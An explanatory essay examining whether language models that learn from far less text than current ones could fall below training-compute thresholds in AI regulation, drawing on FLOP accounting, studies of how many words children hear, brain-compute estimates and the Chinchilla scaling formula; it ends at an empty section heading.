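# Could Sample-Efficiency Gains Undermine Compute-Based AI Governance?

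## Training compute, sample efficiency and how they are linked

Compute-based AI governance uses computation to decide which AI models, developers and data centres need oversight. Its main measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union and the United States have both written rules that give developers extra duties when a model's training compute passes a threshold. Export controls on advanced chips and proposals to monitor large data centres rest on the related premise that nobody can build a highly capable model without a great deal of hardware.

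So far the premise fits the way models learn. They learn language from enormous quantities of text, and processing that text takes a lot of computation. People learn it from far less, perhaps a millionth of the text used to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). If developers closed part of that gap, some might train dangerous models with too little compute to reach any threshold. Whether that follows depends on what determines training compute.

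### Training a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. To make one, developers collect a very large body of writing, clean it, and split it into tokens, the units the model reads. A token is a short run of characters, on average about three quarters of an English word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Small models have about a billion parameters, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

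Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors in predicting text. In the forward pass, the computer runs a stretch of text through the model, which assigns a probability at each position to every token that could come next. The loss measures how far these probabilities are from the token that actually follows. In the backward pass, the computer calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, then moves them all slightly. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict the next token.

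Developers call this long first stage pre-training. It takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training is any training that follows, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good answers, such as code that runs. It can also include distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Since January 2025, however, a growing share of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training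 therefore matters more to total training compute than it did.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed (10^20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros).

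For a language model, a short rule gives a good estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, added across the two passes. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Kaplan and colleagues set out this count in 2020, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same breakdown.

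Apertus, an open model from a group of Swiss universities and research centres, is a convenient example because its developers published the details. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) also added up the model's major operations one by one and got 6.74 × 10^24, about 7 per cent more. Nearly all of the difference is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the same passage. This step takes more computation per token as the passage gets longer, so a formula based only on parameters and tokens leaves some of it out. The multiplier of six is also approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, gives a usual range of 5 to 8. Errors of this size seldom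 matter when the thresholds in use are at least a factor of ten apart.

The rule needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the rule should count only the parameters active on any one token, which may be a small fraction of the total. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

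*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two forward passes before the ordinary training step in reinforcement learning, one for the model to write sample answers and one for a reference model to score them. If the reference model is the same size as the model being trained, the total is about ten FLOP per parameter for each answer token, compared with six per token in pre-training.

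Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed, and the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both approaches, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of mixture-of-experts models, shows how a developer applies them. For the model Thomson-1.0-Large, the hardware method gave about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the same chips at full speed would have performed 7.1 × 10^23. The gap can be much wider, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21 per cent of top speed in steady pre-training. Someone who knew only the number of chips and the running time could therefore calculate the maximum training compute, but not the actual amount.

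### Why regulators count compute

Training a language model with more compute, used well, makes it better at predicting text, and the improvement is regular enough to forecast. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and fitted curves to the results. The curves show that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, provided that the developer divides it sensibly between a larger model and more text. Such relationships, called scaling laws, are the reason to expect a model's ability to depend on compute.

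The remaining reasons are mostly practical. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of text, so a regulator can require precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, during training. The model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and Heim and Koessler point out that they could check a developer's figure without seeing its code or data. Large runs also need specialised chips that are scarce and expensive. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the price of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, so a rule that starts there exempts most universities and small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, also stresses this advantage. Neither work treats compute as a measure of danger. Compute is loosely related to loss, loss to ability,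 and ability to risk, and Heim and Koessler call the result a "very crude proxy" that should only be used to pick out models for closer examination.

Three thresholds recur in the debate. The lowest, 10^23 FLOP, is part of the European Commission's test for whether a model counts as general-purpose AI. The second, 10^25 FLOP, is the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The highest, 10^26 FLOP, entered American policy through an October 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked.

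Training Thomson-1.0-Large used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and took about 88,000 Nvidia B200 chip-hours. At the same rate, 10^23 FLOP would take 64 of these chips less than two weeks, and 10^26 would take nearly 9,000 of them three months. Many useful models are near the bottom of this range. In a table of open models in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, Llama-3.2-1B comes out at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, below all three thresholds, and Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10^24. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a lawyers' summary of the safety report.

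### Two kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given ability. Compute efficiency is how little training compute it needs to reach that ability. It is natural to assume that they rise together, since a model with less to read should have less to do. But the rule of six counts tokens processed, and a model can process the same text many times over. Separating the text from the number of readings gives:

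training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of text × passes over the text

Suppose that four learners all end up with the same ability, by different routes. The numbers are invented.

| Learner | Parameters | Tokens of text | Passes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1 | 6 × 10^21 |
| A tenth of the text, read once | 1 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 6 × 10^20 |
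| A tenth of the text, read a hundred times | 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 | 6 × 10^22 |
| A tenth of the text, read ten times by a model ten times larger | 10 billion | 100 billion | 10 | 6 × 10^22 |

The three learners that use a tenth of the text are each ten times as sample-efficient as the ordinary model. The one that reads its text once also needs only a tenth of the compute. The other two need ten times as much compute as the ordinary model, so a regulator who looked only at compute would consider them the more serious projects. A tenfold cut in text saves compute only if model size times the number of passes grows by less than a factor of ten. This assumes six operations per parameter per token. A new learning method that did more work on each token, for instance by processing it several times before moving on, would raise that number.

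Researchers have already used extra compute to improve sample efficiency in this way. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the amount of text and let compute grow as far as it would help. They repeated the text, enlarged the models, added penalties that keep a model from memorising, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that, at 200 million tokens, the best version of this recipe could match their baseline with 5.17 times less text. Repetition, larger models and averaging all add FLOP, so this advance would have counted as an increase in compute under a threshold.

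Extra compute can replace new text only up to a point. Earlier work reviewed in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but that the gains shrink quickly after that. The hundred passes in the table would therefore do little for a present-day model without a change in how it learns. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that extra compute makes up for missing text less well as models grow and as text becomes more plentiful. Their models had between 14 million and 600 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so compute may be an even weaker substitute at the scale regulators care about, though this is an extrapolation.

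Sample efficiency and compute efficiency sometimes improve together. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with less text, and that the best use of a fixed compute budget was to train a very large model and stop long before it had learned all it could. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) later found that model size and token count should grow together, which shifted the balance back towards text. Both recipes minimise compute when text is plentiful, so they don't show how little compute a learner would need if it extracted far more from each token.

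### The question in two parts

The question is whether sample efficiency could rise greatly and, if it did, whether training compute would fall correspondingly. People learn language from very little of it, which is the main reason to think large gains are possible, although brains differ from language models in many other ways. If sample efficiency rose but compute did not fall, the thresholds would still cover the same models, and the main beneficiaries would be developers with many chips and little text. If compute fell too, a model that now needs 10^26 FLOP might need less than 10^25 or even 10^23.

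Better algorithms can also reduce compute without changing the amount of text, by doing the same learning in fewer operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the size of this saving depends on the scale of the training run. The evidence on training compute and sample efficiency comes from recordings of the language people hear and read, calculations of the compute needed to train a learner as sample-efficient as a person, controlled experiments on models, and estimates from released models.

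## Recordings and surveys: how much language a person takes in

Researchers have measured the language around young children much more closely than the language around older children and adults. Estimates for a whole upbringing therefore start from recordings of the first four years and rely on assumptions for the later years. The totals are rough, but an error of a few-fold matters little when frontier models take in tens of thousands of times more language than a person does, or more.

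### Counting the words around a child

The best-known figures come from observers who visited homes and transcribed what they recorded. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 families in Kansas City for one hour a month over two and a half years, starting when the children were seven to nine months old, and published the results in 1995. Dailey and Bergelson (2021), in *Language input to infants of different socioeconomic statuses*, point out that parents tend to talk more when they know someone is listening, so short recordings can overstate how much they say on a normal day.

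Many larger studies now use a small recorder that the child wears all day. Software in the widely used LENA (Language Environment Analysis) system estimates who is speaking and how much nearby adults say, whether to the child or to each other. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than 40,000 hours of such recordings. The children were between two months and four years old and lived in 12 countries, some in cities and others in farming or foraging communities.

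*A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviewed 13 home-recording studies and found averages ranging from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. These counts leave out speech from siblings and playmates, which most research has neglected, according to Bulgarelli (2026) in *Beyond adult speech*. Children in large households therefore probably hear somewhat more speech than these counts include.

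Parents' reports measure what a child has learned. On the standard form, the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, parents mark the words their child says. To estimate how much a person reads, researchers usually multiply a guess at the number of books by the length of a book.

### The dispute over differences between families

In Hart and Risley's recordings, parents on welfare addressed about 616 words an hour to their child, and parents in professional jobs about 2,153. Over the first years of life, the difference came to some 30 million words. This "30-million-word gap" became famous and inspired programmes that encourage poor parents to talk more to their children. The estimate was based on six welfare families and 13 professional ones. All six welfare families were Black and only one of the professional families was, so the study could not separate the effect of income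 from that of community.

In *Language Does Matter*, Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2018) defended their study contradicting the word gap. They had observed 42 children in five communities. In a poor Black community in Alabama, the main caregivers addressed 1,838 words an hour to the child, three times the figure for Kansas welfare families. Bower, in *Huge 'word gap' holding back low-income children may not exist after all*, reports that poor children overheard an average of 3,203 words an hour. Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues objected in *Language Matters* that the Sperry study included no professional families, which Sperry and colleagues concede, and that overheard talk does little for a child who is just starting to speak.

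Dailey and Bergelson's analysis of 19 studies, covering 1,991 children, explains much of the disagreement. The difference between poorer and richer families was large, about 0.69 standard deviations, in studies that counted only speech addressed to the child, but only 0.17 in studies that counted all speech, which could be due to chance. In the studies that allowed an hourly count, children from low-income, middle-income and high-income families heard on average 1,439, 1,829 and 1,956 words an hour. Bergelson and colleagues found that a mother's education predicted neither the amount of adult talk around a child nor how much the child vocalised, though children who heard more adult talk vocalised more.

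The dispute matters a great deal for schools but much less for comparing people with machines. Hart and Risley's two extremes differ by a factor of three and a half, and children at both extremes learn to talk. Dailey and Bergelson add that children in cultures where adults seldom speak directly to infants learn language at roughly the same pace as others. The low counts are therefore more useful here, because they are closer to the minimum a child needs to learn a language.

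### From words an hour to a whole upbringing

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, gives a lower and an upper estimate of how many words a person takes in. The lower estimate, for children who hear little speech, assumes 100,000 words a month. That makes 6 million words by age five and 24 million by age 20, which Frank rounds up to 30 million. The upper estimate assumes a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and about 240 million by age 20. Adding two or three 100,000-word books a week for 10 to 15 years brings it to about 400 million. A similar calculation on Frank's blog, Babies Learning Language, assumes less reading and reaches 300 million.

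Other estimates fall between these bounds. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million words by college age. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child hears, estimate that a child takes in fewer than 100 million tokens by age 12, according to *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition* (La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues). The competition's larger dataset has 100 million words, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) compares to what a child hears by age 13.

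The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel popularised the comparison with frontier models in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour and so takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Reaching that total takes 15 hours a day for 18 years, or nearly every waking hour. Recordings of children mostly show somewhat fewer than 2,000 spoken words an hour, so his rate is generous unless reading makes up the difference. He also counts each word as one token, but at three quarters of a word per token, 200 million words would be about 270 million tokens. The two errors partly cancel out, and neither is large enough to change the comparison.

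The figures for models are less certain because developers of frontier models seldom publish the size of their training data. Patel gives a range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens without a source. The low end is plausible, since the open model Apertus, which is well short of the frontier, was pre-trained on 15 trillion. The table compares each human estimate with models trained on 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens.

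| Estimate of human input | Words | Tokens | Gap at 10 trillion tokens | Gap at 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, lower total, age 20 | 30 million | 40 million | 250,000 times | 2.5 million times |
| BabyLM dataset, about age 13 | 100 million | 130 million | 75,000 times | 750,000 times |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, adulthood | 200 million | 270 million | 37,500 times | 375,000 times |
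| *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, college age | 350 million | 470 million | 21,000 times | 210,000 times |
| Frank, upper total, age 20 | 400 million | 530 million | 19,000 times | 190,000 times |

The gap ranges from about 20,000-fold to 2.5 million-fold. Patel's "close to a million fold" is near the top of that range and would need a training run of about 200 trillion tokens. In 2023, Frank estimated the gap at 1,000 to 100,000 times, when the largest training set he knew of had 3.6 trillion tokens, according to a leak. Most of the growth since then has come from larger training sets.

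It is also unclear how much of a modern model's training data is new human writing. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating training data, because the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. If the trillions of tokens include such text, or repeated passes over the same text, the gap between a model and a person is smaller in distinct human writing than in tokens processed.

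### Evolution, the senses and breadth

A model begins training with random parameters, while a newborn has a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. It might be fairer to count evolution as the larger part of human training. Frank notes that some psychologists think infants are born with basic ideas of objects, agents and events, which would give them a large head start.

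Patel replies that genes cannot contain anything like a trained network. Patel puts the human genome at about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, whereas a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The mismatch is even larger, because each of the genome's three billion letters needs only two bits, so the whole genome fits in less than one gigabyte. Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings and objectives for learning, and that the brain forms its detailed connections during life.

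This rules out the idea that people inherit something like a finished model. A weaker version of the objection still stands, because a compact set of wiring rules could save a learner an enormous amount of data, and evolution may have needed a vast amount of trial and error to find them. But this version offers little reassurance about compute thresholds. Once researchers had found rules that compact, anyone could copy them, and a developer who used them would need compute for the learning without having to repeat the search.

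The human totals also count only words, but a child who hears "cup" usually sees the cup and may be holding it. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* cautions that comparing human and model tokens may mislead for this reason. Dwarkesh Podcast puts a person's total experience up to adulthood, across all the senses, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A total of 10 billion to 100 billion would shrink the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold, which is still large.

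Patel answers that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra sensory data can't be what makes people clever. Some language research supports this. In DeSmith's *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*, Elika Bergelson, the psychologist who led the 12-country study, calls blind adults' language skills "largely indistinguishable" from those of sighted people. Still, a blind child can hear and touch, and a deaf child can see, so these cases show that no single sense is essential, but not whether a learner with none of them could do as well from the same number of words. Patel also claims, without giving a count, that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, but a deaf child in a signing family may see a great deal of language.

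Another objection is that the comparison matches the wrong kinds of learning. A trained model can often pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This in-context learning looks more like a person learning a new card game than training does. On this view, pre-training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and the gap between people and models in everyday learning may be quite small.

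Frank answers that children acquire this ability from very little language too. A five-year-old who has heard only 6 million words can learn the rules of a new board game at school, whereas in 2023, models trained on human-sized amounts of text showed no in-context learning. Patel adds that even after pre-training, models still need hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides for each new professional skill. An educated person can learn a new programming language with far less help. Comparing human learning with in-context learning is fair if the question is how fast a finished system adapts. But training compute measures what it took to build the system, so a comparison based on it has to include the trillions of tokens used in training.

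The breadth objection shrinks the gap more. Frank points out in a blog post that people expect a model to reason with the whole internet's knowledge, but expect a five-year-old to manage only one small puzzle. A frontier model can write software, discuss tax law in several countries and translate between dozens of languages, and nobody learns all of that in a lifetime. A model needs some of the extra text to acquire this breadth, because no learner, however efficient, can know an arbitrary fact, such as the date of a treaty, that it has never read and cannot infer.

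After reading 200 million words, a model as sample-efficient as a person would therefore not match a frontier model's general knowledge. It might match one well-read person with a specialism, because the upper estimates include years of reading books. Such a system would be much narrower, but some of the abilities that worry regulators, such as expertise in biology or in breaking into computer networks, are specialisms of this kind. Patel notes that breadth is also a commercial advantage, since a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Developers have had less reason to pursue sample efficiency than the size of the gap between people and models would suggest.

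### Why children are a poor blueprint

People reach adult ability from a few hundred million words, along with whatever evolution and the senses contribute, so such learning is possible. It is much harder to infer from people how a machine could do the same, because children and language models learn differently even when they end up with similar language.

One difference is that children's word learning speeds up with age. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) used repeated parent reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. It modelled the odds that a child says a given word as proportional to age raised to a power. If children heard words at a steady rate and each word heard helped equally, the power would be 1. The estimated power ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds rise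 about sevenfold between 20 and 24 months, although the child is only a fifth older and has heard about a fifth more speech.

Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The corresponding figure for the models was about 1, whether Frank followed a single model through training or trained separate models on increasing amounts of text. The models did not show the speed-up even though they had learned from the same kind of language as children, so simpler, child-friendly speech is unlikely to explain the human advantage.

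Frank offers two main explanations. Children's memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, and children use the language they already know to work out what new words mean. The second would be easier to imitate in a machine, but parents' reports can't separate the two. The reports also partly reflect how talkative a child is, and the result comes from fitting curves to data, not from an experiment.

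The order of learning differs as well. La Fiandra and colleagues compared recordings of four children with Pythia-70m, a small language model whose developers saved copies at many points in training. The children began with "a", while the model began with "the", probably because it learns by predicting the next word and "the" is about twice as common as "a" in English text. Both ended up using the two words about equally often. A comparison of four children and one small model is only an illustration, but it shows how different processes can lead to a similar result.

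*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on the recorded input of individual children and concluded that the usefulness of the speech depends on its make-up and variety as well as its amount. The recordings covered a small group of English-speaking families. They also do not measure how much computation a brain performs on each word, and a compute threshold would depend on the equivalent figure for a machine.

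## Calculations: the compute a learner as sample-efficient as a person would need

Nobody has built a machine that learns language from as few words as a person does, so the training compute for one has to be calculated. One approach applies the rule of six to a language model that reads only as much as a person. Another multiplies the brain's rate of computation by the years a person takes to grow up. The scaling laws then show whether developers could match a person's sample efficiency just by making current models larger.

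### A model that reads as much as a person

If a model reads 200 million tokens once, about what Patel assumes a person takes in by adulthood, its training compute depends only on its number of parameters. Nobody knows how many it would need, so the table below uses three sizes. A model with 100 billion parameters would be somewhat larger than the bigger Apertus model. Five trillion is Dwarkesh Podcast's figure for current frontier models. A model with 100 trillion would have one parameter for each synapse in the brain (a connection between two nerve cells). The last column assumes a hundred readings, as a rough allowance for extra work the learner might do on each word.

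| Parameters | One reading (FLOP) | A hundred readings (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 5 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The 100-billion-parameter model would stay below 10^23 FLOP, the lowest of the three thresholds, even after a hundred readings. The 5-trillion-parameter model would pass 10^23 after 17 readings but would still be far short of 10^25 after a hundred. The largest model would pass 10^23 on its first reading and 10^25 on its 84th, but would need more than 800 readings to reach 10^26. But estimates of the number of synapses go up to 10^15, and a model with that many parameters would pass 10^26 within a hundred readings.

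The saving in compute can therefore be much smaller than the saving in text. If every parameter is active on each token, a 5-trillion-parameter model that reads 200 trillion tokens, a million times more than a person, needs 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Cutting the text a million-fold and keeping the model the same size would cut the compute a million-fold. A learner with 100 trillion parameters would cut it only 50,000-fold, or 500-fold if it also read the text a hundred times. If the frontier model is a mixture of experts, it uses less compute, so the saving would be smaller. But even a 500-fold saving would bring this run down to about 10^25 FLOP, well below the American threshold of 10^26.

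### An estimate from the brain

The usual starting point for estimating the brain's computation is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21.

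The method that Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account, estimates that the brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal's effect on the receiving neuron gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks this range plausibly covers learning too, but describes the compute needed for learning as a significant source of uncertainty.

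Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, the nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing, but the results are much more scattered. Hans Moravec's old estimate for detecting edges and motion implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain, while neural networks that predict the retina's signals imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight, partly because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain and changes less with experience.

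Later work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and puts the published estimates between 10^15 and 10^17. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three much higher figures from a 2008 report by Sandberg and Bostrom: 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25. These are estimates of the compute needed to emulate a brain at different levels of biological detail. A machine would not have to emulate a brain just to match a person's abilities. The same page cites a 2018 comparison by Drexler that puts the brain below 10^15.

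Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds. The table multiplies several of these rates by that time.

| Estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP over 18 years | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 5.7 × 10^21 | None |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
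| Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure, from AI Impacts | 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

Carlsmith's best guess falls between the one-reading and hundred-reading figures for a model with 100 trillion parameters. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations start from the number of synapses and assume a few operations per synapse per second. Spread over 18 years, one reading by the 100-trillion-parameter model comes to about two operations per parameter per second, and Carlsmith's best guess comes to between one and ten per synapse per second. If the brain does much more at each synapse than the calculations assume, both figures are too low.

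Carlsmith calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the people who agreed to be interviewed may have leaned towards lower figures. The numbers also estimate how much computation would be enough, which could be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith points out that evolution had to fit the brain into a small volume, run it on little energy, and could never redesign it from scratch, so engineers might find a way to do the same work with less computation.

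Multiplying by 18 years also assumes that a machine could learn as it runs, as a brain does, without a separate training stage that uses more compute. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, made a similar calculation in a 2020 draft report that forecast when AI might have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. One of the report's guides was the brain's total computation from birth to age 32. A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI puts this total at about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times more than Carlsmith's best guess implies over the same period. Cotra thought that even 10^27 was probably too low and settled on a median of about 10^28, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because developers would probably have built such a system already if so little compute were enough. Cotra gave this guide only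 5 per cent of the weight in the forecast.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an online essay, gives a lower estimate of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP for 30 years of human learning. It also argues that FLOP may be the wrong thing to count. It estimates that the brain moves about one byte through memory per operation, while the chips used to train AI perform 100 to 1,000 operations for every byte they can move. If a brain-like learner needs that much memory traffic, it could occupy a lot of hardware for a long time while using few FLOP. Storage could also be a burden, since 100 trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 200 terabytes, however little text the model reads.

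### Why larger models would not close the gap

Larger models need less text to reach the same loss, and by Patel's figures the brain has about 20 times as many synapses as a frontier model has parameters. It is therefore natural to hope that a large enough model would learn as efficiently as a person. A formula from Google DeepMind, the AI company, makes it possible to check. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

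L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The last term is the loss added by limited training, and it shrinks as the model is trained on more text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their findings. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger that had used the same amount of compute.

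The formula adds the two penalties together, so a larger model can remove the penalty for size but not the one for text. At 200 million tokens, the text penalty alone is about 1.95, and the loss can't fall below 3.64 however many parameters the model has. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. That is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens, while a loss of 3.64 is equivalent to choosing among about 38. The figures for 200 million tokens are rough, because that is well below the range to which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula.

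The same formula gives the most text that extra parameters could ever save. Start with a developer who has divided a fixed compute budget in the best way between size and text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so 1 per cent more parameters costs as much as 1 per cent more tokens. The extra parameters cut the size penalty by about α per cent, and the extra tokens cut the text penalty by about β per cent. At the best split the two reductions are equal, since otherwise the developer could lower the loss by moving compute from one to the other. This gives:

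α × size penalty = β × text penalty

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split with calculus. With the fitted values, the size penalty is β/α, or 0.82, times the text penalty, so together they come to 1.82 times the text penalty. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, and the text penalty can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Since the text penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, this happens when the text has shrunk by a factor of:

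(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The limit does not depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for any compute budget. Patel does the same calculation and rounds the answer to about 10. The gap between people and frontier models is at least 20,000-fold, so even unlimited size could account for less than 0.1 per cent of it.

Even the small saving in text requires more parameters and compute, and the requirements rise steeply near the limit. According to the formula, a developer would need 2.4 times as many parameters and 1.2 times as much compute to halve the text without raising the loss. Cutting the text to a quarter would take 12 times as many parameters and three times the compute. Cutting it to an eighth, close to the limit, would take about 12,000 times as many parameters and 1,500 times the compute.

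### How far the limit can be trusted

The limit depends on the fitted values of α and β, and the original ones were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original values fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, as one of their lead authors later confirmed. The corrected values, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, put the limit at about 7.

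The developer's initial split of compute between model size and text matters more. The figure of 8.5 assumes the best split, which for Chinchilla was about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now train far past that ratio because a small model is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains. In such models most of the remaining penalty comes from size, so a larger model could save more text. Qwen3-8B processed 36 trillion tokens according to *ÜberWeb*, or about 4,500 per parameter. By the formula, a larger model could reduce that text by a factor of at most about 100 with the original values and about 350 with the corrected ones. Qwen3-8B processed some 180,000 times more text than a person takes in, so most of the gap would remain.

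The calculation also extrapolates the formula to an infinitely large model, the most extreme case possible. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the runs used for fitting and the runs being predicted. The exact limit is therefore not very reliable, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion.

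Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed that a model reads its text about once, and they reported that their findings held across different datasets only under that condition. The formula therefore doesn't cover reading a small text many times, and only experiments can show how much that helps.

The formula also measures loss, which *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Predicting random web pages well requires broader knowledge than people have, so a learner could have a high loss and still reason well. If so, a learner might match a person's abilities with much less text than the formula implies.

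### Are people on a different scaling curve?

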